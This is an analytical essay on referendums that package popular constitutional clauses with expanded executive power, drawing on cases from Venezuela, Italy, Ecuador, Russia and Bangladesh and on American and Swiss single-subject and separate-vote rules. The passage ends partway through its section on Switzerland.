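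In the more repressive countries, the popular clauses may have mattered very little to the results, because the same governments or their predecessors had won similar majorities without them. In April 1995 Kazakhstan's first president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, asked voters only whether to extend his term to 2000, and officials reported more than 95% in favour. In January 2002 Uzbeks answered two separate questions, one on adding a second chamber of parliament and one on extending presidential terms from five years to seven. The official yes vote for longer terms was about 92%, slightly more than the package received in 2023 and only about 2 points less than the second chamber received.

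In France, too, the size of the yes vote depended more on how freely opponents could campaign than on what the package contained. In 1852, under much tighter political control than in 1870, Napoleon III asked only whether to restore the Empire and won about 97%. In 1870 he offered popular reforms and won about 82%, because opponents could by then publish newspapers and hold meetings.

Repression cannot explain Turkey's 2010 result in the same way. Large parties campaigned for a no, 42% of voters chose it, and a modest shift would have changed the outcome. Turkey's 2017 vote offers a rough comparison, because that package consisted mostly of new presidential powers and had few popular clauses. It won only about 51%, even though the government held the vote under a state of emergency and had jailed many of its opponents. The 7-point difference fits the view that Erdoğan needed popular clauses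 more than Tokayev or Mirziyoyev did, but it does not measure how many votes those clauses added in 2010, because seven years had passed and the powers proposed in 2017 were much greater.

Popular clauses may still help a government that can already produce a majority. They may raise turnout, as they perhaps did in Russia, and they can win praise abroad, as the Turkish package did. Repression also makes the clauses more persuasive, because voters who hear only from the yes side hear mostly about the benefits.

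## Why have some packages lost?

A popular clause can also lose a package votes, because some people will reject the whole package over one clause that most voters like. People who object to different clauses all end up voting no. Hugo Chávez, the president of Venezuela, lost a vote in December 2007 on a large package that included lifting the limit on his terms. In February 2009 he asked voters to lift the limit without the popular clauses, and won.

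### Venezuela in 2007

Chávez had won re-election in December 2006 with almost 63% of the vote, but the constitution allowed only two consecutive terms, so he could not run in 2012. In August 2007 he proposed changes to 33 of the constitution's 350 articles. By 2 November the National Assembly, which his supporters controlled, had added changes to 36 more. Venezuelans then had a month to consider all 69.

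The reform would have let the president, but not governors or mayors, run for re-election any number of times, and would have lengthened the presidential term from six years to seven. It would also have put the central bank under executive control and made it harder to call recall votes against officials, according to CSIS's *Constitutional Referendum in Venezuela*, a briefing from a Washington think tank. The popular clauses would have cut the working day from eight hours to six and created a social security fund for the self-employed. Real Instituto Elcano's *‘Not That Way, Commander’*, an analysis from a Madrid think tank, judged that some of the social clauses were included partly to make the most controversial changes acceptable. Álvarez (2008), in *Venezuela*, points out that the government could have used ordinary laws instead of a constitutional vote to pursue nearly everything except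 the longer term and unlimited re-election.

The opposition asked for a separate vote on the social reforms, but the Assembly refused, saying that splitting the reform would be unconstitutional. A few weeks before the vote, it split the reform into two blocks anyway, at Chávez's request. Block A contained the 33 articles he had proposed and 13 of the Assembly's, and Block B contained the Assembly's other 23. Unlimited re-election and the six-hour day were both in Block A, so voters still could not accept one without the other.

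| Vote | Yes | No | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A, December 2007 | 4.40 million (49.3%) | 4.52 million (50.7%) | about 44% |
| Block B, December 2007 | 4.36 million (49.0%) | 4.54 million (51.0%) | about 44% |
| Term limits, February 2009 | 6.32 million (54.9%) | 5.20 million (45.1%) | about 30% |

The 2007 figures cover about 94% of the returns, and Álvarez notes that months later the electoral council had still not published the rest. The yes votes for the two blocks differed by only about 45,000, which suggests that few voters judged the blocks separately.

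### Why Chávez's voters stayed at home

The package received about 2.9 million fewer votes than Chávez had won a year earlier. *Venezuela post-referendo* (López Maya 2008) reports that the no side gained only about 211,000 votes on the opposition's 2006 total. Chávez evidently lost because many of his own supporters did not vote, but these figures don't explain why.

Some voters were unhappy with the government. The International Crisis Group mentions food shortages, inflation, crime and corruption, as well as concern about the concentration of power. Blankenburg, in *Venezuela*, puts most of the blame on the economy, but adds that many Chávez supporters resented the closure of RCTV, a television channel whose soap operas they had watched for years. Blankenburg was advising the vice-president at the time, so she had some interest in blaming something other than the reform. But Chávez also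 admitted serious failings in his government in an address to the Assembly in January 2008.

Real Instituto Elcano gives more weight to the reform itself. Many of Chávez's supporters probably did not understand it and did not want to give him unlimited authority. Some opposition groups also frightened people about private property and even the custody of children. The text kept private property but added new forms of collective ownership.

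Other clauses threatened people whose help Chávez needed. The reform would have abolished parish councils and moved power away from governors and mayors. Some of these officials belonged to his own movement, and they did what they could to defeat it.

No survey taken afterwards showed how much each reason mattered. Block A lost by about 117,000 votes, and Chávez would have won if roughly one in 25 of his missing voters had turned out and voted yes. The shortages, the television channel and the fear for private property could therefore each have changed the result.

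### How objections add up

The pension package in the hundred-voter example had one clause that almost everyone liked. The next example has two popular clauses, one of which has determined opponents. As before, voters accept a package if its total value to them is above zero.

| Group | Voters | Longer presidency | Shorter working day | Land reform | First two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
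| Loyalists | 30 | +2 | +1 | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| Small landowners | 25 | −1 | +2 | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Landless workers | 15 | −2 | +1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| The leader's opponents | 30 | −4 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −2 |

The longer presidency loses 30 to 70 on its own but passes 55 to 45 when combined with the shorter working day. When the leader adds land reform, which would win 75 to 25 on its own, the package loses 45 to 55.

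Land reform wins over the 15 landless workers but drives away the 25 small landowners. The other 60 supporters of land reform do not change their votes, because the loyalists were already voting yes and the leader's opponents still vote no. The clause's effect depends on how many people it moves in each direction, so a proposer who looked only at its 75% approval would wrongly expect it to help.

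The 55 no voters object to different parts of the package. The landowners oppose land reform but would accept a longer presidency in return for a shorter working day, while the leader's opponents would like land reform but oppose the longer presidency. Neither group is a majority, but together they defeat the package because everything in it is put to a single vote. This is the reverse of a logroll, in which minorities combine to pass a package.

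In Venezuela, many of those who objected seem to have stayed at home instead of voting no. When a yes voter abstains, the yes side's margin falls by one vote, compared with two if that voter switches to no. But abstaining is easier for people who still like the leader, so a package can lose many more votes this way than the no side gains.

### Venezuela in 2009

In January 2008 Chávez was already talking about a separate question on re-election, which he called a small amendment. He returned to the idea in November, after his party won most of the governorships in regional elections. The constitution barred a rejected reform from returning during the same parliamentary term, so his supporters used the simpler amendment procedure. Hidalgo (2009), in *A la segunda va la vencida*, has serious doubts that this was constitutional.

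The first version again covered only the president. Penfold (2009), in *The Constitutional Referendum in Venezuela*, reports that almost 66% of people polled rejected unlimited presidential re-election, including nearly a third of Chávez's supporters. In early January 2009 Chávez extended the proposal to governors, mayors and legislators, as an allied party had demanded.

Voters therefore faced one question on five articles. The electoral council described the change as increasing the people's political rights and allowing anyone in elected office to stand again, without using the words "term limit". The yes side gained about 1.9 million votes compared with Block A and the no side about 0.7 million, so nearly three quarters of the additional votes went to Chávez.

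The wider proposal probably helped by giving other politicians a reason to campaign. Hidalgo says that allied parties, governors and mayors had done little in 2007 because only the president stood to gain from unlimited re-election. In 2009 they were also campaigning for their own jobs. The new question was still a small package, but its added benefit went to the politicians who bring out voters, whereas the 2007 package had offered benefits to the voters themselves. The change also made it harder to accuse Chávez of wanting an exception for himself.

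The electoral council paid for both sides' campaigns in 2007 but for neither in 2009, when the opposition had just spent its money on the regional elections. The government mobilised public employees and used state resources almost without limit. Penfold thinks this imbalance was decisive.

Carlos Aponte Blank, writing in the same publication, describes focus groups in which some Chávez supporters feared that a yes vote would make him president for life, with no further elections. The yes campaign explained that he would still have to win each election. Better information helped the proposer in this case because these voters had overestimated the power clause, though voters can also overlook one.

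Popular benefits also remained part of the 2009 campaign. The 2007 ballot had combined them with Chávez's re-election. The 2009 question included no benefits, but Chávez told voters that the opposition would take away the *misiones*, his government's social programmes. Voters who believed him therefore had a reason to keep him in office.

### Italy in 2016

On 4 December 2016, Italians voted on a constitutional reform by Matteo Renzi's government. VareseNews' *Referendum costituzionale* (2016) reported that the ballot question repeated the law's title. That title listed an end to the equal powers of the two chambers of parliament, fewer members of parliament, lower running costs, the abolition of an advisory council on the economy and labour, and a revision of the rules on regional powers.

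Italians disagreed about whether the reform would enlarge executive power. Supporters said it would make lawmaking cheaper and faster and would barely change the prime minister's own powers. Critics replied that a government would no longer need the Senate's consent for most laws, and that a new electoral law gave the winning party a majority in the other chamber. Both sides described the text correctly. The Senate clause would have removed a check on governments, but many democracies have a weaker upper house than Italy's.

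Valerio Onida, a former president of the Constitutional Court, and the law professor Barbara Randazzo tried to have the question split. They asked a Milan court to refer the 1970 law on referendums to the Constitutional Court because it did not require each question in a constitutional referendum to deal with one subject. Randazzo and Onida (2016) argued that an Italian constitutional referendum differs from a vote to ratify a new constitution. Rules against packages usually exempt such ratification votes.

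The judge, Loretta Dorigo, rejected their suit and a similar one by a group of lawyers on 10 November (Blitz Quotidiano's *Referendum ricorso Onida respinto dal tribunale di Milano*). In a commentary on the decision, Rivosecchi links the single question to the idea that parliament settles the content of a reform and voters can only oppose it in the referendum. An administrative court in Rome had already rejected a complaint by two opposition parties that the wording favoured a yes. It held that independent bodies had drafted the question (ANSA's *Petitions against referendum question rejected* (2016)). Onida and the lawyers lost their appeals on 2 December, two days before the vote (ANSA's *Milan court nixes Onida referendum appeal* (2016)).

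The reform then lost by 59% to 41%. In September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters approved one of its popular parts, a cut in the number of members of parliament, as a separate measure. The two proposals differed in detail and were four years apart, but the second result makes it unlikely that voters rejected the 2016 package because of this part.

### When the package becomes a vote on the leader

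Few people can weigh 69 articles in a month, so many use their opinion of the proposer as a guide. Leaders sometimes encourage this. In 2007 the yes campaign first promoted the attractive social clauses. When support slipped, Chávez said that "whoever votes 'No' is voting against me". His slogan, "SI-gue con Chávez", combined the Spanish words for "yes" and "carry on".

Making the vote a test of loyalty was a reasonable gamble for Chávez, who was more popular than his reform. Álvarez notes that he had turned earlier votes into judgements on himself and won them. But in 2007 he had five years left in office, so his supporters could reject the reform without removing him. McCoy, in *Venezuela Reins in, Doesn’t Reject, Hugo Chávez*, thinks most of them remained loyal but refused to treat the vote as a test of loyalty.

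Renzi made the opposite mistake. He said repeatedly that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents an extra reason to vote no. A voter who liked the reform but wanted Renzi gone even more now had a reason to reject it. The political scientist Bergman analysed survey data on the referendum and found that people who thought badly of the government's performance were more likely to vote no, though their opinions of the reform's contents also affected how they voted.

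Once people are voting on the leader, they pay less attention to popular clauses such as a shorter working day, and those clauses lose much of their effect. But leaders may make a vote personal because they are already losing, as Chávez did, so a defeat after a personal appeal does not prove that the appeal caused it.

### Does bundling reliably help the proposer?

Chávez asked Venezuelans to approve unlimited re-election twice in fourteen months. He lost in 2007, when the package included a six-hour working day and a social security fund, and won in 2009 without them, with a vote share more than 5 points higher. But by 2009 he had also dropped the clauses that people feared, and he had a better campaign and more willing allies. He might have done even better with a package of only unlimited re-election and the six-hour day.

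Objections to different parts of a package can add up only if people are free to voice them. Venezuelan students, bishops and former allies of Chávez campaigned openly against the 2007 reform, and Italy's opposition parties campaigned openly against the 2016 one. Kazakh landowners or Egyptian judges with similar grievances would have had little chance to persuade voters.

A package's chances also depend on what its popular clauses would change. A six-hour day would have raised costs for employers, and many officials would have lost their posts under a new map of local government. The Russian guarantees of 2020 mostly repeated existing law and took little from anyone, which may be one reason Hale found no backlash among liberals when he mentioned the marriage clause. A government that mainly wants the power clause is therefore safer with promises that change very little, because each real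 reform creates opponents.

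## Can voters gain from accepting such a trade?

A government can safely promise something that changes little, but voters who accept the promise may be giving up a real check on power in return. The pension seekers in the hundred-voter example came out 2 points ahead because they valued the guarantee at 3 and the power clause at −1, but both numbers were guesses about the future. If the leader later neglects the guarantee, or uses the new power more harshly than they expected, their yes vote leaves them worse off than under the status quo.

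### Rights in exchange for power

Rosalind Dixon's 2018 article *Constitutional Rights as Bribes* argues that many such trades are likely to disappoint the people who accept them. Leaders who want to stay in office past a term limit can stage a coup or rig an election, but other governments may then cut off aid or expel the country from regional bodies. Changing the constitution lawfully is less risky but usually needs broad support. Social movements can mobilise their members to provide that support, and many have made new constitutional rights their main goal. A leader gives up little by offering them those rights in a constitution that also extends his time in office or gives him more control over other institutions.

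Dixon calls the rights a bribe because the offer leads people to support a change they would normally resist. She does not accuse the movements of corruption.

A movement that gains rights by helping to weaken electoral competition also weakens its own means of enforcing those rights. A party that expects to stay in power has much less reason to respect them than one that may lose the next election, after which its rivals could retaliate. A party that stays in power also chooses more of the judges over time, and its police and prosecutors decide which protesters to arrest.

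The package can be worth less than the sum of its parts. Suppose a voter values a pension guarantee at 3 points under independent courts, but at only half a point under courts that the president controls. If the voter values the power clause at −1, the package is worth −0.5 rather than 2, and the voter should reject it.

### Ecuador and Fiji

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gave rights to nature and required the government to consult indigenous communities before mining or drilling on their land. It also let President Rafael Correa serve a second consecutive term, which the old constitution had not allowed, and dissolve the legislature if it kept obstructing his national development plan. Indigenous organisations held meetings across the country in favour of the draft, although Correa had clashed with them before. They had wanted a right to veto mining on their land but settled for consultation.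 The constitution also banned extraction in protected areas, but the legislature could grant an exception at the president's request.

In 2009 a legislature dominated by Correa's allies passed a mining law, and the Constitutional Court relied on the exception to uphold it. A provincial judge later dismissed a suit against a large open-pit mine in the Amazon. Dixon cites research on a 2010 memo, reportedly sent to judges, warning that they would be personally liable for losses if they blocked investment projects. In 2015 the legislature abolished presidential term limits without a referendum, with the approval of a court where Correa had placed almost every member.

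Fiji's 2013 constitution combined popular measures with expanded executive power, but it was never put to a referendum. Frank Bainimarama, the military commander who had seized power in 2006, asked an independent commission to write a draft. He rejected its text, which threatened his electoral prospects, and the government wrote another. The final version ended the system of ethnic seats, which appealed to Fijians of Indian descent, and promised health care, housing and water. It also gave the prime minister wide control over the civil service and made the army responsible for the country's well-being as well as its defence.

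Bainimarama's party won 59% of the vote in 2014. His government expanded access to water, electricity and housing, but it still required permits for opposition meetings, and parliament excluded three opposition members for the rest of the term for "unparliamentary language". The government did more to fulfil the rights that helped it win votes than to protect those that might have helped its opponents.

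Leaders combined rights with power in these cases, but that doesn't show that the rights decided the outcome. Correa's approval stood between 75% and 80% in 2007, so his constitution might have passed without the environmental clauses, and Fijians had no vote that the rights could have influenced. Dixon claims only that bargaining played some part.

The rights have also fared better since 2018 than her account would suggest. Correa left office in 2017, and in a referendum the next year with seven separate questions, about 64% of voters chose to restore the limit on re-election. In 2021 a Constitutional Court with different members relied on the rights of nature to stop mining in Los Cedros, a protected cloud forest. In 2023 voters decided to end oil drilling in part of the Yasuní national park, where Correa had allowed it. In Fiji, Bainimarama lost power after the 2022 election, which was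 held under his own constitution.

Ecuador's experience supports Dixon's view that rights need independent institutions, because the strongest ruling on the rights of nature came only after Correa left office. But it also shows that a right can go almost unused for years and still benefit people after the leader is gone.

Dixon proposes separating the rights from the power. She would encourage countries to amend constitutions rather than replace them, because a new constitution has to settle everything at once, which encourages such trades. She also suggests making changes to elections or presidential terms harder to pass than new rights. Anyone who combined the two would have to pass both under the stricter procedure, so movements would do better to ask for the rights alone. She admits that a dominant party is unlikely to adopt such a rule, and that it would block some useful bargains. Ecuador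 already had several procedures for changing its constitution in 2015, some harder than others, and the court let Correa use the easiest.

### When voters may want fewer checks

The best argument for accepting the trade is that checks and balances may not serve ordinary voters. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) presents a model in which a poor majority knowingly votes to free the president from the legislature's control. In the model, checks stop a president from taking public money, but this also makes the president cheaper for a rich minority to bribe.

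Suppose taxes raise 100 units. A president without checks keeps 20 and gives 80 to the poor. With checks, the president can keep nothing and gives the poor all 100. But if the rich manage to organise and offer a bribe, the tax money goes to them and the poor get nothing.

| | President gets | Poor majority gets |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 20 | 80 |
| Checks, no bribe | 0 | 100 |
| Checks, bribe | the bribe | 0 |

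If the chance of a bribe is q, the poor can expect 100 × (1 − q) with checks and 80 without. They are better off without checks when q is above 20%. More generally, they gain from giving up checks when the chance of a bribe exceeds the share of tax revenue that an unchecked president would keep. If presidents care enough about the poor to give them something even after a bribe, the chance has to be higher for the poor to gain.

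The rich cannot profitably bribe the unchecked president, who comes from the poor group, cares about it to some extent, and has already taken as much money at its expense as seemed worthwhile. A bribe large enough to change the policy would cost the rich at least as much as they gained. A president who has taken no such money, however, will do a great deal for a small bribe.

Acemoglu and colleagues apply the model to three new constitutions that strengthened presidents. Voters approved Venezuela's in 1999 with 72%, Ecuador's in 2008 with 64% and Bolivia's in 2009 with 61%. In each country, earlier presidents had promised change and then abandoned it or failed to deliver it. Abdalá Bucaram won Ecuador's 1996 election on a redistributive programme, switched to austerity and lost office within a year. A later Ecuadorian president, Rafael Correa, told the legislature in 2007 that his government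 was not for sale, and mocked opponents for looking for "the man with the bag" of bribes. In Bolivia, the share of people satisfied with democracy rose from 24% in 2005 to 50% in 2009.

This fits the model, but there are other possible explanations. Bolivia was earning much more from gas in those years and had its first indigenous president. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence does not establish their mechanism as the cause, and that none of the presidents explicitly argued that checks make a president cheaper to bribe.

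The model is also a limited defence of package votes, because its voters decide on checks and balances in a separate referendum. It explains why a majority might want an unchecked president, but that majority would approve the power clause even if it stood alone, so a leader would not need to hide it or sweeten it with rights of nature or a shorter working day.

The example also ends after a single term, and the unchecked president always keeps 20. A real president who has gained control of courts and elections may later keep 50. The poor would then prefer the checks but may no longer be able to restore them. Dixon is concerned with this later period. Better courts would be a safer remedy where a country can build them. In the model, voters are more willing to keep the checks when a court is likely to stop bribes, and they never give the checks up if the court always stops bribes and nobody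 can bribe the judges.

### A package that limits the executive

Voters can gain from a package that no side would accept piece by piece, such as the bargain between small and large regions over a second chamber. Such a package may also restrain the executive, as Bangladesh's July Charter was meant to do.

After an uprising in 2024, Bangladesh's interim government under the Nobel laureate Muhammad Yunus negotiated the charter with political parties. The charter proposed a limit of two terms for prime ministers, more independent courts, and parliamentary committee chairs from the opposition, DW reported. It would also create an upper house of 100 members, allocated by proportional representation. Bangladeshis voted on the charter and elected a parliament on 12 February 2026. The ballot paper listed four questions, but voters had to give one answer to all of them, according to ConstitutionNet's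 *Bangladesh’s Referendum and Reforms*.

The yes side won. ThePrint reported a first official count of 48.1 million votes to 22.6 million, on a turnout of about 60%. The election authorities later corrected the figures, and The Daily Observer (2026) put the new total at 69.2 million valid votes. The Commonwealth observers' report, *Bangladesh Parliamentary Elections and Referendum, 12 February 2026*, gives 47.2 million yes votes, about 68% of that total. The observers also noted that few people knew much about what was in the charter.

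Yunus was not standing for office, so he was not using popular clauses to gain power. But the bargain was less complete than it seemed. Bhuiyan notes in *Bangladesh’s 2026 national election and referendum* that the Bangladesh Nationalist Party won two-thirds of the seats that day with a manifesto that differed from the charter in key areas. Under the referendum text, the charter would bind the winning parties, but a commentator quoted in The Daily Observer described a crisis over how to carry it out, because the parties had never all agreed on it. Three days before the vote, ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, had observed that the referendum relied on a simplified mandate to settle deeply contested questions.

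Because voters gave one answer to the whole package, a new government that dislikes one of the limits can say that people were voting for the others. A single yes vote therefore gives weak protection to the parts of the bargain that restrain later governments.

### What became of the Russian pension guarantee

In Russia, one can compare how the two halves of the same package have fared. Before 2020, only an ordinary law required yearly pension increases, and parliament could set it aside by passing another. It did so in 2016, during a recession. Pensions rose by 4% that year, after prices had risen 12.9% the year before. Instead of a second increase, pensioners received a single payment of 5,000 roubles the following January. Parliament also stopped indexing the pensions of people who still had jobs.

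The constitutional guarantee of 2020 makes no exception for working pensioners, yet the state kept withholding the yearly increases from millions of them for more than four years after the vote. Parliament restored their indexation in July 2024, with effect from January 2025. The state still adds the increases they missed between 2016 and 2024 only after they leave their jobs.

Other pensioners did get an increase every year, but not obviously because of the constitution. The first increase after the vote, 6.3% in January 2021, followed a schedule that parliament had set in 2018, when it raised the retirement age, and was smaller than the 8.4% rise in prices over 2021. In June 2022 the government added an extra 10%, but the constitution did not require this, since it sets no amount.

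The clause stops parliament from abolishing indexation for everyone by ordinary law. But another 4% increase like the one in 2016 would probably still comply, and the authorities evidently thought that excluding working pensioners complied too. The clause may have helped working pensioners argue their case, though any effect was slow.

The term reset needed no further legislation. Putin used it in March 2024 to run for and win a term that the old constitution would have denied him, months before working pensioners saw any increase. The wording of the two clauses explains part of the difference. To benefit from the reset, Putin only had to register as a candidate. A pensioner who wants a larger increase depends on a parliament that writes the rules and on senior judges whose removal the president can now propose. Dixon describes this dependence, although the Russian authorities had also neglected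 indexation before the 2020 amendments.

### Do longer lists of rights protect people?

Voters tend to think that adding rights to a constitution has no downside. *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* (Chilton and Versteeg 2025) reports a survey of 4,046 Chileans in August 2022, a few weeks before Chile's referendum on a draft constitution with an unusually long list of rights. Of those asked directly, 77% thought more constitutional rights were better. In an experiment, respondents imagined a country adding 5, 10, 15 or 20 rights to its constitution and predicted what would happen to an existing right to health care or gender equality. On average, they expected it to improve, however many rights the country added.

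This belief makes rights attractive as popular clauses. It does not guarantee a win, since 62% of Chilean voters rejected the draft.

Evidence from other countries is less encouraging. Chilton and Versteeg compared the number of rights in each constitution between 1946 and 2018, out of a possible 102, with a score for how well the government respected human rights in practice. After allowing for wealth, population and level of democracy, countries near the top of the range for constitutional rights scored about half a standard deviation lower than those near the bottom. They also tracked the scores from five years before to ten years after the adoption of 96 new constitutions. Scores fell by about 0.3 standard deviations in the 23 cases with at least 55 rights, relative to the 73 with fewer. The two groups' scores had moved in parallel before adoption.

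Their explanation is that no government can fulfil every right on a long list, so it chooses among them and can violate one right in the name of another. Russia's 1993 constitution lists many rights. When members of the punk group Pussy Riot went to prison in 2012 for a protest in a cathedral, officials defended the sentence as protection for religious believers. The next year, legislators justified a ban on "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" as protection for children.

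Chilton and Versteeg acknowledge that they cannot prove that long lists cause the harm, because countries do not adopt rights at random. The result is also statistically significant only when the cut-off for a long list is at about the 65th percentile or higher.

A more basic problem with applying the study to package votes is that it sorts new constitutions by their number of rights, not by what else they changed. Ecuador's 2008 constitution has the most rights, 84. If leaders who seek more power also offer more rights, the added power may have caused the damage, rather than the rights. Russia's 1993 constitution also created a strong presidency, and the ten years over which the study measures Russia's decline included two wars in Chechnya. Whether the rights or the added power caused the damage, voters would be wrong to assume that a long list of rights makes up for weaker checks.

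### Could the benefit have come without the power?

In most of these cases, the popular measure could have been adopted without the expansion of power. Russia's parliament could index pensions whether or not Putin ran again, and had been doing so for most pensioners. Ecuador's courts could protect forests under a president barred from immediate re-election. Bainimarama had promised equal votes before the commission began its work, and he could have kept that promise without giving the prime minister so much control. Turkey could have adopted the rights clauses of 2010 without changing how judges were chosen.

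In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, poor voters who want redistribution have good reason to accept the clause expanding the president's power if the rich can buy any president who is subject to checks and the courts cannot stop them, because redistribution then depends on that clause. A leader who makes this argument should be able to say which earlier reform failed, who blocked it, and how the new power would have prevented that. Correa could give a plausible answer about economic policy, but not about the rights of nature, which his new powers mainly helped him to override.

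Even when the government could have provided the benefit without the new power, a voter who doesn't expect the benefit to be offered separately may be right to accept the trade, provided it lasts. But the gain is relative to a status quo that the government chose to leave in place.

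## How do single-subject and separate-vote rules work?

Single-subject and separate-vote rules forbid combining unrelated measures in one bill or ballot question, and courts decide what counts as unrelated. The rules are meant to let voters decide on a pension guarantee, for example, separately from a longer presidency. Such rules go back more than two thousand years.

### From Rome to New Jersey

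Roman citizens voted on laws in assemblies that could accept or reject a proposal but not change it. In 98 BC the Romans banned laws that combined unrelated provisions, and Houston traces the single-subject rule back to that ban. Cicero explained the ban's purpose in a speech of 57 BC, arguing that when several matters are joined, people may have to accept something they don't want or reject something they do. The Senate enforced the ban in 91 BC by declaring that the laws of the tribune Marcus Livius Drusus did not bind the people because he had passed them in violation of it.

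New Jersey's 1844 constitution limited each ordinary law to one object and required the legislature to submit constitutional amendments so that people could vote on each "separately and distinctly". More than a dozen states had a similar clause on amendments by the late 1870s.

California adopted the single-subject rule in 1849 and the separate-vote rule in 1879. Its first constitution limited each law to one object but let the legislature decide how to put amendments to voters. Three delegates to the second convention each proposed requiring separate votes on amendments, and the convention adopted the idea without debate.

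### Three rules with different targets

California now has three rules of this kind, and they apply to different people.

| Rule | Who drafts the measure | Who votes on it | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subject per bill | Legislators | Legislators | 1849 |
| A separate vote on each amendment | Legislators | The public | 1879 |
| One subject per initiative | Citizens' groups | The public | 1948 |

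According to Briffault's *The Single-Subject Rule*, the most common version of the rule applies to bills and has produced thousands of court decisions. In an Illinois case that Gilbert describes, the state's supreme court dismissed a gunrunning charge because the law behind it, a broad act against gangs, drugs and other problems, broke the rule by covering more than one subject.

The single-subject rule for initiatives covers proposals that citizens put on the ballot by petition. Under it, the California Supreme Court in 1999 removed an initiative that would have cut legislators' pay and given the court itself the job of drawing electoral districts. The pay cut was obviously popular, but the people who added it were not in government.

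The separate-vote rule is the most relevant to the packages in Russia, Turkey and Venezuela, where people in office wrote the question and the public could only accept or reject it. Only this rule applies when officials ask voters to change the constitution. Single-subject rules cover bills, which legislators put to one another, and initiatives, which come from outside government. The American separate-vote rule usually binds the legislature, so in a country where the president can propose amendments directly, as Chávez did, the rule would have to cover the president too.

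California's legislature once argued that the separate-vote rule stopped election officials from splitting up a proposal that legislators had decided to keep together. The state's supreme court found no support for this reading in the rule's text or history, and no court in the nearly 30 other states with such a clause had ever adopted it.

Such rules are less common in national constitutions. Houston lists only Portugal, Ireland, Australia and Switzerland, and Ireland's rule only partly fits. A bill to amend Ireland's constitution may not contain any other kind of proposal, but it may contain several amendments.

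### The lenient test in California

The California Supreme Court's *Californians for Open Primary v. McPherson* (2006) concerned a package the legislature had put together two years earlier. A citizens' initiative, Proposition 62, proposed sending the two leading candidates in a primary to the general election, whatever their parties. The legislature responded with an amendment guaranteeing each party's leading candidate a place in the general election. It combined this with an unrelated change, under which the state would use money from selling surplus property to repay its bonds. The initiative's supporters said the second change made the first more attractive because it seemed to save voters millions of dollars.

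The court held that changes may share a ballot question if they are "reasonably germane to a common theme, purpose, or subject". Themes like "government" or "public welfare" are too broad, since almost any change would fit them. The legislature did not argue that party primaries and bond repayments passed this test, and the court ruled that combining them broke the separate-vote rule.

Most American courts apply a similarly lenient test. In 1882 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a single vote on holding legislative sessions every two years instead of annually and changing terms of office and election dates. It reasoned that separate votes on every detail could make the constitution practically impossible to amend. Voters might approve most of a reform but reject the one detail that made it work.

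Another reason California's judges chose the lenient test was that they already applied it to initiatives and thought it would be odd to restrict elected legislators more than private citizens. This argument is weaker when an amendment affects the legislators' own hold on office, because they then have a personal interest in how they combine the measures. But legislators need a two-thirds vote in each house to propose an amendment, so more than a third of either house can block a package.

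### Stricter tests

In 1900, Mississippi's supreme court adopted a much stricter test, requiring a separate question for any change that could stand alone. It struck down an amendment providing for popular election of both supreme court judges and trial judges, because voters might have wanted to elect only one of the two groups. The court abandoned the test in 1914, after a legal scholar had criticised it as too narrow. Arizona still uses a version of it, under which changes may share a question only if they "should stand or fall as a whole".

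Oregon's supreme court adopted a moderately strict test in 1998. An amendment fails if it would make two or more changes that are "substantive" and "not closely related". The court has interpreted "closely related" narrowly. In 2002 it struck down term limits that voters had approved ten years earlier, because the initiative had covered both state and federal offices.

Florida's courts ask whether a measure has "oneness of purpose". Hasen and Matsusaka (2010) point out in *Some Skepticism About the “Separable Preferences” Approach to the Single Subject Rule* that the state's supreme court reached opposite results in two cases on the same day in March 2006. The court rejected an initiative to create a districting commission and require single-member districts, but accepted one that banned both same-sex marriage and similar civil unions.

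Court rulings on crime and victims' rights measures vary with the test applied. In 1982 California's supreme court upheld an initiative that dealt with restitution, safe schools, evidence, bail and the use of earlier convictions. Oregon's supreme court struck down a victims' rights initiative in 1998 because it changed the rules on searches, murder verdicts, bail and jury service. A similar dispute reached Pennsylvania's supreme court in 2021, though the legislature had drafted that measure.

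The Pennsylvania amendment, known as Marsy's Law, would have given crime victims many rights through a single ballot question, including rights to restitution, to notice of hearings, to speak at some of them, and to refuse requests for evidence from the accused. The court asked whether the changes were interrelated enough to form one amendment. They all concerned victims, but a right to restitution can work without a right to refuse the accused's requests. In *League of Women Voters of PA v. Degraffenreid*, Todd (2021) wrote for the court that the single question had denied voters their right to decide on each change separately.

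The choice of test affects which popular measures a government can bundle with an expansion of executive power. Under California's test, a government could not easily combine a reset of presidential term limits with a pension measure, but it could probably combine the reset with a rule that presidents must publish their tax returns, since both concern the presidency. Under Mississippi's old test, the reset and the tax-return rule would need separate questions, because either could take effect without the other.

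Separate questions may still be linked. In 1982, Maryland's highest court held that the legislature could put two court reforms to voters separately and make one depend on the approval of the other. The court thought the two reforms could have gone in a single question anyway, so the link did not let the legislature combine anything it would otherwise have had to separate. But the same link between unrelated measures would work like a package vote.

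### What happens to a package that breaks the rule

A court can keep an unlawful package off the ballot, cancel it after the vote, or split it into separate questions. In the California case, an appeal court voted two to one to split the package. Voters approved both parts in November 2004 and rejected Proposition 62. The party clause could therefore win without being tied to the bond money, though nobody could have known this from a vote on the package.

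The supreme court ruled in 2006 that splitting had been the wrong remedy, because the legislature had given two-thirds approval only to the combination. If courts split such packages, two groups of legislators that each lacked the votes for their own amendment could combine the two, wait for a court to separate them, and get both onto the ballot. The normal remedy is therefore to block the whole package or cancel it. The court still left the two amendments in force, because no legislator could have expected the appeal court's unusual order and voters had considered each part separately.

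Pennsylvania held the vote in November 2019 while the case continued. About 74% voted yes in unofficial returns, but a lower court had barred the state from certifying the result, and the 2021 decision made that ban permanent. The amendment failed despite its large majority because voters had not been able to vote on its parts separately.

A court that removed only one part after the vote could make matters worse. Hasen and Matsusaka warn that sponsors could use sweeteners to get a measure passed and then have the courts remove them. In a package vote, a leader could keep a power clause that passed with the help of voters who wanted a pension, even though the court had struck down the pension. Cancelling the whole package avoids this and gives drafters a reason to separate the measures, because they could otherwise lose both.

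### Switzerland and Italy

Swiss voters must approve every change to the federal constitution. Under Article 194, each partial revision must respect the "unity of subject matter", whether parliament or a citizens' initiative proposes it. The rule is meant to keep voters from having to "face a dilemma" because one proposition combines several matters, according to a longer formulation that Houston quotes.

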